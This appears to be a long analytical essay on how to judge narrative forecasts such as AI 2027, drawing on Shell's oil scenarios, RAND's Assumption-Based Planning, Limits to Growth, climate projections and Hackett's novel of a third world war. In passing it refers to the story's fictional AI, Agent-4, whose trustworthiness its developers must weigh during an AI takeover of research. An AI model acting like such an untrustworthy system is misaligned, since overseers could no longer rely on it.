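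That inference is uncertain. Tetlock's experts worked through many scenarios, whereas most readers of *AI 2027* read one story written by someone else, and LeCompte describes the evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy as limited. Scenarios also need not reduce accuracy. In later forecasting tournaments, organisers trained some participants in scenario development, including the rule that the probabilities of all the options must total 100%, and trained others in probabilistic reasoning. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins, in *Better forecasting*, considers it a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgement.

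### The case against forecasting by story

Critics of narrative forecasts consider findings like these reason enough to distrust the whole form. After describing the Poland experiment, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurists "tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions".

*The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a post in the newsletter Future Scouting, describes *AI 2027* as speculative fiction presented as rigorous analysis. Its main charge is that graphs, equations and technical appendices create an "illusion of rigor" by making guesses look like tested science, and that the public can't easily tell the difference. The post calls this use of mathematical form "mathiness". It also objects to precise dates for very uncertain events, and to a focus on extreme outcomes at the expense of gradual progress. It argues that a responsible forecast would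 give probability distributions, check its models against historical data and consider mundane futures as well as dramatic ones.

The charge of false rigour is partly justified. titotal reports in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that Lifland agreed with some criticisms of the timelines model and promised several changes. Readers who assumed that the model produced the story's dates would also have trusted those dates too much, since the dates came before the model.

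The complaint about missing uncertainty is weaker. The forecast includes probabilities alongside the story, and Future Scouting itself quotes a revised estimate of 25 to 40% for superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The post also criticizes the story for presenting catastrophe as inevitable, although the story has an ending in which humans survive. Still, the story is the part most people read and remember, and it contains few of these probabilities.

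Forecasters who gave up stories would still lack a method that works well for this subject. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and Delphi, a method in which experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds. It found that all of them have fundamental weaknesses in forecasting rare events with large consequences, and that scenario planning, which is not meant to produce forecasts, has problems too. A probability distribution for the arrival of superintelligence conveys uncertainty that a single date leaves out, but its numbers may be no better founded.

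### What concreteness exposes

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project defended concrete stories in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. It proposed that anyone with a plan for advanced AI should try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better, and argued that many plans would fail this test.

For example, a politician may want America to beat China to AGI (AI with human-level general abilities), but a scenario writer has to say what happens next. If China starts a crash programme and is a year behind, the writer must decide whether America sabotages it, offers a bargain or just enjoys a year of economic growth. Retraining displaced office workers is also harder to write into a scenario than to propose, because the writer has to choose their new jobs, and AI that can do all office work might soon learn those too. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm might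 prevent some dangerous products, but it would do little to help OpenBrain in October 2027, when the company must choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead.

The AI Futures Project also found a gap in its own plan while writing a later scenario. Its staff wanted the US and China to agree to pause development before AI could outperform human programmers. They then realised that each country would need a way to check the other's compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they also changed their view of what real governments should do first. That change makes this case better evidence for the method than the invented examples.

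Concrete detail also helps critics, because a specific step is easier to dispute than a general warning. Marcus could list eight doubtful conditions because the story laid out a specific sequence of events. Tversky and Kahneman warned about scenarios but accepted that detail has value. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than one of 3% to 12%, though the wider range is more likely to be right. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities.

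The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. A story does not show which of its parts the authors are confident about or which ones matter most to the argument, and it would be awkward to write, "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". Authors can become surer of a story while remaining confused about the parts they glossed over. They may also overestimate its probability because they can picture it easily, an error that psychologists call the *simulation heuristic*. The group recommends policies that would work in many futures and suggests writing several scenarios with different starting points. The British government's science office, GO-Science, did something similar in June 2026 for *AI Scenarios 2030*, combining six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting stories.

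Even a story that survives scrutiny is poor evidence that its events will happen, because a skilled author can write a coherent path to almost any outcome. Suppose such an author would manage to write a coherent story 99% of the time if the core of a forecast were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A coherent story then has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 (0.99/0.90), which should move a reader who began at 30% to only about 32%. Failure would be much more informative, with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 (0.01/0.10), which should move the same reader to about 4%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why writing a scenario is a better way to find faults in a belief than to confirm it.

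### How much to discount

Detail makes true and false predictions alike seem more probable, so these experiments are not evidence about whether AI will automate its own research. In 1982, the same bias would have made a detailed forecast of an invasion of Poland or of the Soviet Union's collapse seem more probable, and the Soviet Union did collapse in 1991.

A story's vividness is little evidence for or against its forecast. Suppose a reader gives the core forecast of *AI 2027* a 20% chance before reading it and 45% afterward. If the whole increase came from how real the story felt, the reader should return to 20%. Dropping to 5% because the story is vivid would also be a mistake, since that would treat a persuasive style as evidence that the core forecast is false.

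When a detailed forecast makes a reader more confident in its predictions, some of the increase usually comes from its arguments, which are worth keeping. A reader can separate them from the story by restating each one without the plot. For example, the claim that AI systems that do AI research would speed up the development of better ones takes one sentence, and anyone can compare it with data on how much AI speeds up research now. Plot details such as the Chinese spies and the leaked memo make the claim easier to picture but give no reason to believe it.

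## How companies and armed forces separate assumptions from story

Military and corporate planners write stories about the future to help them decide what to buy, build or sell. They have had to work out which parts of a story a decision depends on, and their methods are also useful for judging a narrative forecast. Many planners hold that their stories are not predictions and so cannot turn out wrong, which is true of some of their scenarios but less true of the most famous ones.

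### Herman Kahn at RAND

Herman Kahn became known for studying nuclear war at RAND, a research institute that advised the American armed forces. He had no record to learn from, because no two countries had ever fought each other with nuclear weapons. Michaels (2024) recounts in *Politically unthinkable* that when an Air Force officer doubted the advice of Alain Enthoven, a civilian at the Pentagon, Enthoven replied, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

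Kahn therefore wrote scenarios of how a war might start, spread and stop. DeWeerd (1967), in *Political-Military Scenarios*, explained that defence analysts mostly used "scenario" to mean an account of the events leading up to a crisis. Such an account gave them a setting for weighing decisions and playing war games.

*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) collects passages in which Kahn explained his purpose. He thought most people avoided thinking about nuclear war because they believed either that it could not happen or that it would kill everyone. He wanted them to consider the many cases in between. In 1965 he published a ladder of 44 rungs leading from a minor crisis to all-out war, which gave strategists a list of the moves open to each side. He called it a "methodological device" and said nobody had to follow any of its paths to the top.

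Kahn compared his artificial examples to physicists' simplified models. In *Closed System*, a review of Kahn's 1962 book, Shuttleworth objected that Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions. The comparison with physics has a weakness because physicists can check their models by experiment, and nobody could do that for a nuclear war. Kahn had a better answer for people who found his scenarios far-fetched. He had once told colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and the result seemed too implausible.

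He also made forecasts in his own name. In 1962 he estimated that the world would stay in equilibrium for "a small number of decades". Unlike a rung on the ladder, that estimate could prove wrong. Researchers later scored his forecasts about technology.

### Pierre Wack at Shell

Pierre Wack directed the group that wrote scenarios for the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell from 1971 to 1981. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the first of his two *Harvard Business Review* articles on the work, distinguishes *predetermined elements* from *critical uncertainties*. Predetermined elements are events "that have already occurred (or that almost certainly will occur)" but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, high water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that. Critical uncertainties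 are the important questions that remain open.

Wack's early scenarios contained only uncertainties. In France he made four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would loosen its control of the oil market. The scenarios pointed to conflicting strategies and gave managers no way to choose between them. Another four scenarios, for the whole company, had the same fault.

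His team then studied what each oil-producing country would want to do. Oil companies were counting on Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But that would earn the Saudis more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would soon start to shrink, which gave it a reason to seek higher prices instead of higher output. Meanwhile, American production of natural gas had stopped growing, and Japan's demand for oil was rising by about 20% a year. The world would soon want more oil from the Gulf than the producers had reason to supply.

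In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three described a supply disruption in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other three assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and the team wrote them mainly to show how much would have to go right. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required explorers to find huge reserves in every oil region at once, producers to sell all the oil that consumers wanted, and no war or accident to interrupt supply while there was no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were five independent regions, the chance that all five would yield enough would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

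By 1973 Wack considered the disruption predetermined, but he was uncertain when it would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would react. He also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. He thought only two developments could delay it. Explorers might find reserves as large as the Middle East's in a country that could easily spend the income, or consuming countries might seize control of the producers. He ruled both out. An earlier Shell study had named another possibility, a long worldwide depression that kept demand down. By listing such exceptions, the planners made it possible to check their reasoning before any disruption occurred.

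### Did Shell foresee the 1973 oil shock?

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo and prices soared. Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling or not replacing refineries and other installations. *How scenarios help navigate an uncertain world* (2022), published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, goes further. It gives the emergence of a powerful energy cartel as an example of the events that Shell's group analysed, and adds that this is "precisely what happened" with OPEC. But OPEC had existed since 1960, several years before Shell set up the group.

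Wack's own account is more modest. His 1972 scenarios put the disruption two years too late, and in the months after he presented them, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on them. He implied that some managers believed them only when the embargo began. Michael Jefferson, who worked on scenarios at Shell and elsewhere for fifty years, opens *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) with "No-one can foresee the future with certainty" and credits scenarios with highlighting opportunities and challenges. Harvard Business Review (2013) concluded that Shell's planners had foreseen the 1970s oil crises "to some extent".

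Shell's planners correctly predicted a shortage caused by producers who had reasons to hold back oil, but they did not predict its date or the war that set it off. They still deserve considerable credit because the prediction was risky in Popper's sense. In 1971, a panel of business executives had expected inflation of about 4.5% and only mild recessions throughout the decade. Shell's claim that the scenarios were worth billions of dollars is harder to believe, because it depends on what the company would have done without them, which nobody can observe.

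### Assumption-Based Planning

Wack relied on a small team's judgement to find out what mattered. RAND turned the search into a procedure for the US Army, which was trying to plan 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described it in *Assumption-Based Planning*. Dewar's 2002 book of the same name introduced the term "load-bearing", which engineers use for a wall that holds up a building.

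Planners begin by listing the assumptions behind an existing plan. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans, whether or not anyone doubts it. Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find, so planners ask what would have to be true for each choice in the plan to make sense. The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's new doctrine, eight of them unstated.

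The next task is to pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. In the 1993 version, which uses "important" to mean load-bearing, an assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was important because its doctrine relied on them. Its assumption that it would have allies was not important, even though it had spent a great deal preparing to fight alongside them, because its doctrine would stay the same if it fought alone.

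An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. People asked to imagine such events tend to extend recent trends. To prevent this, the team told 16 analysts and Army officers to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep and having to say what the Army's job now was. Each could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, which revealed the changes they thought possible and important. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman, and another was whether the United Nations now had the military strength to enforce sanctions. A no to the first or a yes to the second would threaten the doctrine's assumption that the Army would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability.

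Planners then choose *signposts*, which Dewar and colleagues define as events or thresholds that show "clearly" that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. The Army had trouble meeting that standard. A UN intervention in place of the United States would be some evidence that the UN was taking over, but Dewar and colleagues thought that even seven in a row would leave room for doubt. An Army workshop found no single event that would settle the question. Signposts for the long-range weapons were much easier to find, because a rival would probably demonstrate a countermeasure before deploying it and the Army knew roughly how long deployment takes.

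Planners take *shaping actions* to try to make an assumption hold, or to make it fail if they prefer. The Army could protect its long-range weapons by paying for research on countermeasures, but it had little influence over the future of the UN.

*Hedging actions* prepare an organisation for the failure of an assumption. To find them, planners write a story in which the assumption has failed and work out how they would respond. In the workshop's story, the UN kept the peace using regional armies, and the US Army had a minor role abroad and a smaller share of the budget. The participants redesigned the Army as a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for domestic assistance and training, and a group of full-time soldiers to train the reserves.

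The Army would not have to do all this at once. The planners compare how much warning a signpost would give with how long a response would take. If the Army expected two years' warning but needed five years to retrain its officers, it would have to begin before the signpost appeared.

In this procedure the story comes last, and its purpose decides which details matter. Suppose an enemy in the story defeats the Army's long-range weapons. An engineer who must restore them needs to know exactly how the enemy did it, but a general rewriting doctrine mostly needs to know that the weapons no longer work. For the general, the enemy's method is an illustrative detail.

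A plan and a forecast can also depend on different assumptions. In Dewar's example, rain would spoil a plan to have dinner on a restaurant's patio. But it would hardly affect a forecast that the restaurant will still be in business next year. An assumption is load-bearing in a plan if its failure would change what people should do, and in a forecast if its failure would change what they should expect.

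Intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise, the key assumptions check. They write down their main judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including assumptions that had seemed too obvious to state. For each assumption, they ask why they believe it, what could make it false and whether the judgement would still hold without it.

There is little independent evidence of how well Assumption-Based Planning works. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove its value, and that the test was whether planners found it useful. Dewar later admitted that prevented surprises are difficult to count. He described a manufacturer whose plans assumed that the economic boom of the 1990s would continue. His team pointed out this assumption in late 2000. The market fell before the company had fully considered that the boom might end, and Dewar could say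 only that the company was "not entirely surprised".

### Can a planning scenario be wrong?

Shell's "three miracles" scenario is the best evidence for the view that planning scenarios cannot be wrong. Wack's team thought it practically impossible and wrote it to show managers that their ordinary plans depended on it, so counting it as a failed forecast makes no sense. Shell's six scenarios of 1972 also contradicted one another, so at least five were certain not to happen, however good the planning was.

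On this view, a scenario resembles a fire drill, which isn't mistaken just because the building never burns down. Wack wrote that he aimed to change how managers saw the world, and Harvard Business Review says that Shell's method "has never really been about predicting the future". *Scenario planning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Arie de Geus, who led Shell's strategic planning, found scenarios useful mainly because of the decisions people made after writing them. A scenario can fail by that standard too, and strategy+business reports that most companies struggle to turn the futures they imagine into effective decisions.

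The fire drill comparison suits the "three miracles" scenario much better than it suits Wack's predetermined elements. His definition covers rain that has already fallen, but it also covers events that "almost certainly will occur", which are predictions. He wrote of the oil disruption, "we knew it would happen." If a depression had kept demand low for 15 years, he would have been wrong, and Shell might have sold refineries it needed.

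Planners sometimes rely on assumptions that later fail. Shell's managers assumed that demand for oil would always grow faster than the economy. In 1978 another large oil company, well respected for its forecasting, published a range for future demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. Army planners had assumed for decades that they would keep a large force in Europe, and the disappearance of the Soviet threat would have seemed one of the least plausible reasons for that assumption to fail. Dewar and colleagues warn that planners who wanted a shorter list might have crossed it off.

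A set of scenarios can also leave out what actually happens. None of the six that Shell's managers saw in 1972 had the disruption arriving before 1975, and the phantom scenarios of 1973 covered only delays. Dewar acknowledges that his procedure cannot guarantee a complete set. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method RAND developed later, which runs computer models hundreds or thousands of times to test a plan under far more conditions. This makes an omission less likely, but a cause the modellers overlook will be missing from every run.

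Michaels finds a more serious omission in scenarios of nuclear war. Their writers usually assume that a leader has decided to use nuclear weapons, then work out what happens next. No leader has made that decision since 1945, despite dozens of wars and crises involving nuclear states. DeWeerd (1973), in *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, blamed defence researchers' usual practice of writing scenarios for a crisis or war that their client had already chosen.

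Planners can use games to test a step that a story omits, without waiting for a war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the economist Thomas Schelling ran games in which officials responded to events such as an uprising in East Berlin. He found it extraordinarily difficult to keep the crisis going. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that whatever Schelling did, the players "damped it down". The games are evidence against any story in which such a crisis leads easily to nuclear war, although players in a game do not face real danger. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

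Governments also use nuclear scenarios to justify buying particular weapons, and that justification depends on a claim about probability. If a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 5%. A planner can recommend it while expecting no loss, so a year without one would not show that the advice was bad. But if there was good reason to put the chance at one in a thousand, the advice was bad, however vivid the scenario.

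Someone who presents a scenario as a best guess claims much more than someone who presents it as a 5% chance worth insuring against. Kokotajlo and his co-authors tried to predict accurately in *AI 2027*, so if an assumption their forecast depends on fails, they cannot excuse the failure by saying that the story was only an aid to thought. They can say that about illustrative details, provided that they identified those details as illustrative before events proved them wrong.

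## How earlier scenarios were judged afterwards

In 1967 Herman Kahn, known for his scenarios of nuclear war, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the century ended. Researchers have since checked that list, as well as a 1972 computer model of the world economy, a set of climate projections and a general's story of a third world war. They used quite different tests, several of which could not settle the question people most wanted answered.

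### A hundred technologies for the year 2000

Albright (2002) found in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that fewer than half of the innovations forecast in *The Year 2000* arrived on time. He asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, a 3 meant that it had not happened yet, and a 4 or 5 meant that the expert thought it wrong or baffling. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed, as Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear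 explosives for mining.

The pass mark affects the result. If four experts had given a forecast a 1 and the other four had given it a 3, it would have averaged 2 and counted as accurate, although half the panel thought it had not happened. Andy Hines, a futurist who graded the same list, found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close, so counting the near misses would bring the total to 74%. Albright's experts disagreed most about vaguely worded items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes, as an example of precision, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. A forecast that specific leaves much less room for disagreement.

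A hit rate of 45% is hard to interpret without a comparison. Muehlhauser points out that nobody is known to have polled other experts in 1967 about the same innovations, so it is unclear which of Kahn and Wiener's successes were risky predictions in Popper's sense.

The results can also be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They added a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning a chance of between 17% and 83% for each. Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the main 100 a chance above 83%. If so, they should have expected at least 83 successes, and they got about 45. Calling 100 innovations "very likely" is also hard to reconcile with their statement that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

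When Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with no more than about 50% in any other field. He thought this was because computing already had sustained trends in 1967. Its components were becoming more capable and cheaper, and each fall in cost made it easier for more people to invent further uses. He advised forecasters to look for similar trends. The advice is sensible, but Albright found the explanation after seeing the scores, and one successful field can't show how often such trends stop.

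Other collections of old forecasts have scored better than Kahn and Wiener's. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott rated the overall accuracy of forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 as quite high. Bryce Space and Technology analysed old long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy and found that they were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so a reader can't correct a forecast by adding a standard number of years to every date.

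### *The Limits to Growth* and scenarios that agree until they part

Critics often fault *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a prediction it never made, that the world economy would collapse by 2000. The economy was still growing in 2000 in every one of the book's scenarios, as Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*. Even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated the error.

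The team's computer model, World3, links population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the "standard run", society carries on as it had between 1900 and 1970, and the system collapses around the middle of the twenty-first century. The "comprehensive technology" scenario adds recycling, pollution control, higher crop yields and practically unlimited resources, which delay the collapse until late in the century. In the "stabilized world" scenario, people also choose smaller families and fewer material goods, and the system does not collapse.

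Turner compared all three scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. He left out the years before 1970 because the team had calibrated the model with data from that period, so agreement there would have been no real test. The table gives some of the differences between each scenario and the data in 2000. A plus sign means the scenario was too high.

| | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
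|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Food per person | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per person | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best by a wide margin, so it is fair to conclude that the world had not adopted the technologies or the restraint described in the other two scenarios.

But one of the perfect scores is misleading. The standard run got the population right because two errors cancelled out. Its birth rate was about 15% too high and its death rate about 40% too high, and a check of the total alone would have missed both errors. Suppose the true figures were 22 births and 9 deaths per thousand people, giving growth of 13 per thousand. The model's figures would then be 25.3 and 12.6, giving growth of 12.7.

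The more serious problem is that the parts of World3 that cause the collapse had barely begun to operate by 2000. One is the share of industrial capital needed to extract resources. In the model, this share stays at 5% until nearly half of the resources are gone, then climbs steeply to 60% when a quarter are left, and industry has too little capital for anything else. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the resources remained in 2000. The other is pollution, which in the model cuts life expectancy by 10% once it reaches 40 times its 1970 level. Turner measured pollution by the carbon dioxide that had built up in the air since 1900, which by 2000 was 2.7 times its 1970 level.

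A rival model with the same equations for growth, but no steep rise in extraction costs and no serious harm from pollution, would have matched the data for 1970 to 2000 about as well as World3 did. It would also have predicted no collapse. The likelihood ratio between the two models is therefore close to 1, and thirty years of agreement with the data should barely change anyone's mind about which is right.

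Turner argued that because the sectors of World3 affect one another, a serious flaw in one would have produced visible errors in several. That is a good reason to trust the parts of the model that were already active. But a faulty equation for the damage from pollution at 40 times the 1970 level would cause no errors while pollution was only three times the 1970 level. Turner wrote that fully confirming the model would require either the collapse itself or separate reasons to think its thresholds were accurate.

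Another 15 to 20 years of data did not settle the matter. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* compared ten variables with four scenarios from the 2004 edition of the model, including one she added to the comparison, which has twice the original resources and in which pollution causes the collapse. Counting ties, the comprehensive technology scenario was the closest fit for seven variables, the doubled-resources scenario for six, the standard run for four and the stabilized world for three. No scenario fitted the other two variables well enough to count.

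The standard run, which had fit best in Turner's comparison, had dropped to third. Of the two scenarios now ahead of it, one ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. Compared with the latest data Herrington used, both were 5% too low on population, and they were 2% and 1% too low on human welfare. She allowed a 20% margin for errors in the model and the data, so differences this small could not show which fit better. The scenarios move much further apart after 2020, so the comparison begins to test the prediction that made the book famous only after that date.

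Revising the model makes its record harder to judge. Herrington used a version that the team had recalibrated, in which the scenarios diverge later than they did in 1972. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, then adjusted the inputs again to fit recent data. They still got a collapse in the coming decade, but most variables peaked higher and a few years later. Data used to adjust a model can't also count as a successful prediction by it, so each recalibrated version has to be tested against later data.

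### Climate projections and the wrong emissions

Climate scientists have a way to deal with a forecast that can fail for two reasons. A projection of warming depends on how much the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much of them people emit. A physicist can be right about the climate's response without any special knowledge of emissions, which depend on economic growth, technology and politics.

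Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, tested projections published between 1970 and 2007 in two ways. They first compared the projected warming with the warming that occurred. They then compared the amount of warming for each unit of *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause, in watts per square metre. McKitrick (2020) describes the logic as splitting a projection into two factors:

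projected warming = warming per unit of forcing × projected increase in forcing

As an invented example, suppose a model projected that forcing would rise by 0.6 watts per square metre in a decade and that the world would warm by 0.3°C. Emissions then grew more slowly than projected, forcing rose by 0.4 and the world warmed by 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model's ratio of 0.5°C per watt was right. A second model projected 0.2°C of warming from a rise in forcing of only 0.25. Its temperature was right, but its ratio of 0.8 was 60% too high, so it would badly overestimate future warming even with perfect emissions figures. The second model would therefore do better on a test that compares only temperatures, although the first was more accurate about how much warming a given rise in forcing produces and would do better on a test of that ratio.

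After allowing for the differences in forcing, Hausfather and colleagues found that 14 of 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". That is a stronger conclusion than Turner could draw, because the main process in the models, in which more greenhouse gas brings a certain amount of warming, had been operating throughout the period. The conclusion does not automatically extend to sudden changes that had not begun, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

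The method works because scientists can estimate forcing without using the temperature forecast, and because warming is roughly proportional to forcing. It also treats every projection alike, so the correction can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Correcting the inputs of only the failed forecasts would be making excuses for them.

A forecast of AI progress could get similar treatment if its author stated how much computing power companies would have and how much progress that power would bring. If companies then bought half the expected chips, critics could still test the second claim. Separating the two claims would be harder than in climate forecasts, where warming in one year has little effect on emissions in the next. In *AI 2027*, AI does the research that produces better AI, so slow early progress reduces one of the inputs to later progress.

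### The war of August 1985

General Sir John Hackett, a former commander of NATO's Northern Army Group, published *The Third World War: August 1985* in 1978. He wrote it as a history looking back from 1987. In the story, Soviet troops enter Yugoslavia, and a week later the Warsaw Pact attacks NATO with conventional and chemical weapons. The armies fight to a stalemate, and NATO wins after a limited use of nuclear weapons, a victory that Wavell Room (2019) calls "rather convenient". The book sold three million copies, and according to War Room, published by the US Army War College, Ronald Reagan spoke of its influence on his thinking.

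The war in Hackett's book did not happen in August 1985, so he was wrong if he meant it as a prediction. But he said that the book "is not prophecy", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World War III; A novel warning*. While preparing it, he had asked people in Europe and the United States what minimum improvement in NATO's defences would let the alliance survive a first assault. His main claim was therefore conditional. NATO would probably lose if the Warsaw Pact attacked and NATO had not strengthened its defences.

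The Soviet Union did not attack, so Hackett's fear that NATO was too weak was never tested in war. The peace is still some evidence against it, since a weak NATO would have been a more tempting target. Suppose the chance of a Soviet attack by the end of 1985 was 4% if NATO was as weak as Hackett feared and 2% if it was not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98, and a reader who had thought it 50% likely that NATO was too weak should now think it 49.5% likely. People who said in 1986 that events had proved Hackett wrong about NATO's weakness were treating very slight evidence as decisive.

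Military planners could also have tested the claim by counting ammunition, timing how long reinforcements took to cross the Atlantic in an exercise, and estimating how much warning NATO would get. The warning mattered because NATO might have held with two weeks' notice but lost with none. Defence-in-Depth's *General Sir John Hackett’s The Third World War* (2016) explains that Hackett thought mobilisation would almost certainly come before a war, as in 1914, whereas Close, another author of the time, imagined a surprise attack with no prior mobilisation.

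Events did test another of Hackett's assumptions, about what would start a war. In his story the Soviet leaders go to war because they fear that the balance of power is turning against them and that internal weakness will bring down their state, and they hope a war will restore order at home. By the end of the 1980s Soviet leaders faced such a decline, and in 1991 their state broke up without an attack on NATO. This is evidence against his assumption because the condition he described came about. It isn't conclusive, since the leaders by then were different from the ones he had in mind in 1978.

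The story's ending is poor evidence about who would have won. According to Reason's *The Empire Disintegrates*, Hackett's original manuscript ended with a decisive defeat for NATO and the withdrawal of American troops from the Continent, and NATO officials who knew of it were disturbed. The published book ends in a NATO victory. The two versions make a reasonable pair of conditional forecasts if Hackett changed the ending because he had added stronger defences to the story. But if he changed it to make the book more welcome, the victory is not evidence about the balance of forces. In either case, readers could not tell from the published ending that an earlier draft had ended the opposite way.

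### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Hackett wanted governments to act, so one could judge his book by whether it led to better decisions instead of by whether the war came. Companies that use scenarios often want them judged the same way. This is difficult because a company's profits depend on far more than its planning method, and firms that are already strong may have more time to write scenarios. One study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but its design couldn't rule out that they were stronger to begin with.

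Researchers have therefore looked at whether scenarios change what people think. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments, all on students, and two reached opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and market shares. They widened their forecast ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident, but the experiment had no control group. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates about such things as the world's population over the next five decades. Those who read scenarios became more confident than a control group.

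Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with executives, planners and other specialists whom American transport agencies had invited to advise them on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The specialists gave their opinions a few days before a workshop. At the workshop, each spent the morning on one of three or four scenarios and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon they heard the results for all the scenarios and then gave their opinions again.

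Many of the specialists changed their minds, but overall they became neither more nor less confident. At a state transport department, 55% of the judgements changed in direction or confidence. At an ocean port, 70% changed, while average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. After the morning session, the judgements that changed became more favourable to an investment 63% of the time if the group had voted it useful in its scenario, compared with 47% of the time across all changed judgements. Specialists who had been completely certain beforehand were much less likely to change their judgements.

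These results are weaker than they look. The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and people who answer the same survey twice often give different answers anyway. The measure of usefulness also came from the same people's votes. A specialist who came to favor a new rail line during the discussion would tend both to vote for it and to rate it more highly afterwards, even if the scenario hadn't influenced their opinion.

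In a third study, at a federal agency, 27 experts recommended how firmly to commit money. Before the workshop, they chose the least flexible option, funding specific projects, in 65% of their recommendations. Afterwards they chose it in 50%, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. Flexibility helps when the future is uncertain. For example, a state that has set aside money for its ports in general can respond if trade moves from one coast to the other. But flexibility can also mean delay, and many American roads and bridges needed repair however trade changed. The study found that the workshop had influenced the experts, but it could not show that their new recommendations were better.

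It also could not show whether their forecasts had become more accurate. Average confidence of 81% at the port was appropriate if about 81% of the recommendations turn out to be right, and nobody will know that for decades. A forecast can be accurate or useful without being both. Shell's 1972 scenarios got the date of the oil shock wrong but still gave managers a good reason to prepare, while even a perfect forecast would have been useless to the managers who ignored it. The freight studies therefore do not contradict Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts forecast less accurately after working through scenarios. An exercise might make people worse at estimating probabilities but better at choosing plans that still work when something unexpected happens.

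### Where the lessons agree and where they conflict

In all these cases, a check was informative only where a rival view implied a different result. Satellite broadcasting could have been a good test of Kahn and Wiener, but nobody can say how good without a poll of what people expected in 1967. Growth until 2000 was no test of a collapse around 2050, and peace in 1985 was hardly any test of NATO's strength. For *AI 2027*, the years before AI takes over research are a weak test of its predictions for the years afterwards, unless a critic can name something that should already look different in the earlier years if those predictions are wrong.

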